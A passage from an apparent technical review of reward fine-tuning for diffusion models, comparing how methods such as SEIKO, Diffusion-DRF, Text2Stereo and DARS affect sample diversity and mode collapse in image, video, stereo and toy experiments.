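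Their objective also included a KL penalty, so the lemma for reward alone doesn't strictly apply. They weighted the reward 30 times as heavily as the penalty for MNIST and 1,000 times for CIFAR-10, which correspond to temperatures of 0.033 and 0.001. At temperatures this low, some narrowing would occur even at the objective's optimum. The CIFAR-10 model collapsed less despite its lower temperature, perhaps because it receives a class label. Given the label "ship", it can't easily switch to naturally redder subjects, whereas the MNIST model has no label and can change which digits it draws.

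Beyler and Bach's MNIST experiment is stronger evidence on this point because they counted the digits. An exact brightness reward made zeros far more common than ones.

### Optimising with few measurements

In laboratory design, each true reward may require an experiment. Kang and colleagues imitated this by limiting the number of LAION Aesthetic measurements to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 over four rounds. In each round, the model generates images, LAION Aesthetic scores them, a stand-in reward network trains on the scores, and the model trains against the stand-in. An uncertainty bonus raises the reward for images that the stand-in cannot yet score well.

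SEIKO, the direct-backpropagation method in this test, ended with far less diversity than SQDF and a much weaker KL penalty. A second version of SEIKO, with a different uncertainty bonus, had slightly higher diversity (0.32 against 0.24) but a lower aesthetic score (7.49 against 7.80). The diversity figure varied so much between the three runs (standard deviation 0.24) that the improvement could be due to chance.

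The failure differs from the one in TFBind. The reported aesthetic scores come from the true scorer, so SEIKO's images did score well, but they matched the prompt less closely, which the aesthetic score ignores. A policy-gradient run trained directly on the true scores also had a poor average ImageReward score, −1.35, though with a standard deviation of 1.30. A better stand-in for the scorer would not fix this, because the true score itself leaves out something the user needs. The test uses Stable Diffusion, so it covers the measurement limits of laboratory work but not its data.

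### Video and stereo images

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator, by backpropagating through the last few sampling steps. The reward comes from a frozen vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images and video. For each caption, the method prepares questions about content, physics and visual quality, with reference answers that each include a verdict and an explanation. Training changes the generator so that its videos make the vision-language model more likely to give those answers. For physics and quality questions, the vision-language model also receives a real video that matches the caption.

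The comparison uses VBench-2.0, a video benchmark with its own diversity score, and takes each method's best checkpoint:

| Reward used in training | VBench-2.0 overall | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.99 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign, a learned video reward | 53.55 | 52.4 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 64.4 |

Optimizing PickScore halved diversity even at its best checkpoint, so the collapse also occurs in video. Results differed greatly between rewards, so the choice of reward matters a lot in a run of practical length.

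*Diffusion-DRF* blames single-number rewards for reward hacking and presents its detailed answers as an alternative. But the training loss averages the log-probabilities of all the answer words, which also gives one number per video. The lemma therefore applies, and the method only delays the collapse, which still happens after about 3,000 steps. It also uses about 3.2 times as many GPU-hours as VideoAlign. Its advantage may come from the real videos, since each caption has its own reference and the gain over the base model disappears when the references are missing or mismatched. Human raters judging agreement with the text, not variety, preferred its videos in 29% of comparisons and the base model's in 17%.

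Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in *Text2Stereo* to make left and right views of a scene for headsets and 3D displays. One reward measures how well depth estimated from the left image alone agrees with depth estimated from the pair. They cited AlignProp's finding that full backpropagation leads to mode collapse and adopted its random truncation, but did not retest the finding or measure diversity.

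Training on the stereo rewards without a prompt reward raised the stereo score from 0.414 to 0.985 and lowered the prompt score from 0.237 to 0.205. In principle, any scene with consistent views can get a perfect stereo score, so the reward has many tied maxima and doesn't require the images to become alike or to match the prompt. Some scenes probably get high scores from the depth networks more easily than others. To keep the images matched to the prompt, Garg and colleagues added HPSv2 as a reward, which raised the prompt score to 0.264, with a stereo score of 0.949.

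### Testing against a known distribution

These experiments show that samples become less varied, but not how far they are from the correct distribution. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, measured this directly. A small policy network starts at one corner of a unit square, moves up and to the right, and chooses where to stop. The reward has four equally high Gaussian peaks, each with a standard deviation of 0.075. The goal is to stop at each point with probability proportional to its reward R(x). (Setting R(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/λ) would turn this into the tilted distribution.)

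Their method, DARS, divides each reward by an estimate of how crowded that area is:

R̃_i = R_i/ρ_i, with ρ_i = Σ_j exp(−|y_i − y_j|²/(2h²))

Here y_i is the position or feature vector of sample i, and h sets the size of its neighbourhood. The sum runs over samples in the same training group. If the density estimate were exact, an area visited with probability p would contribute p × R/p = R to training, so areas visited more often would have no extra advantage.

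Shekhawat and colleagues drew a million samples from each trained policy and compared DARS with ordinary GRPO and a GFlowNet. The last row below is worked out from the mean rewards, assuming round clusters centred on the peaks:

| | Correct value | GRPO | DARS | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at peak 1 | 25% | 0% | 25.4% | 31.8% |
| Share at peak 2 | 25% | 0% | 25.2% | 18.7% |
| Share at peak 3 | 25% | 0% | 25.8% | 28.6% |
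| Share at peak 4 | 25% | 100% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| Mean reward | 3.54 | 6.96 | 4.59 | 3.44 |
| Standard deviation within a peak | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

GRPO lost three of the four peaks and nearly all the spread within the fourth. DARS got the shares almost exactly right, but its clusters were about a quarter too narrow. The neighbourhood estimate could explain the narrowing because it blurs the density. Training settles when the blurred density matches the reward, so the real clusters have to be narrower than the reward's peaks. A neighbourhood width of about 0.05 would produce this much narrowing. The GFlowNet's shares were less accurate than those of DARS, but its cluster width was more accurate.

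In a second experiment, a language model rewrote prompts for a frozen Stable Diffusion model. Under GRPO, the language model learned to give nearly the same rewrite every time. With one of the language models and a combined reward for aesthetics and prompt agreement, DARS raised the Vendi Score of the images from 8.76 to 13.04. But CADS, which changes only the sampler and needs no training, reached 12.93, and its images matched the prompt better.

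DARS uses policy gradients, and the square has no pretrained base model, so neither experiment tests reward backpropagation. The DARS experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher could train a small diffusion model on a known mixture, choose a reward with a known formula, and calculate the correct share and width of each type of sample. Measuring both after fine-tuning with each method would show whether reward gradients mainly narrow each type while policy gradients eliminate whole types.

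### When one good answer is enough

Drug and protein design need many distinct candidates because the computed reward is only a guess at what will work in the laboratory. If each candidate has a 10% chance of working and failures are independent, testing 20 different candidates gives an 88% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for testing 20 copies of one candidate. Similar candidates often fail for the same reason, so a partly collapsed set falls in between. Image tools that offer several options and generators that make training data for other models also need variety.

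Other tasks need only one good answer. Someone looking for the strongest binder among known DNA sequences does not need the second strongest if the measurements are exact. In stereo generation, the left-hand view and the camera positions should almost fully determine the right-hand view, although users still want varied scenes.

A collapsed model can be acceptable in such cases, but only if the reward captures everything that matters. *Diffusion-DRF* includes a test that trains each model for 100 steps on a single prompt, so variety across prompts is irrelevant. With PickScore or VideoAlign as the reward, the videos changed style or became visibly distorted, and still matched the prompt poorly.
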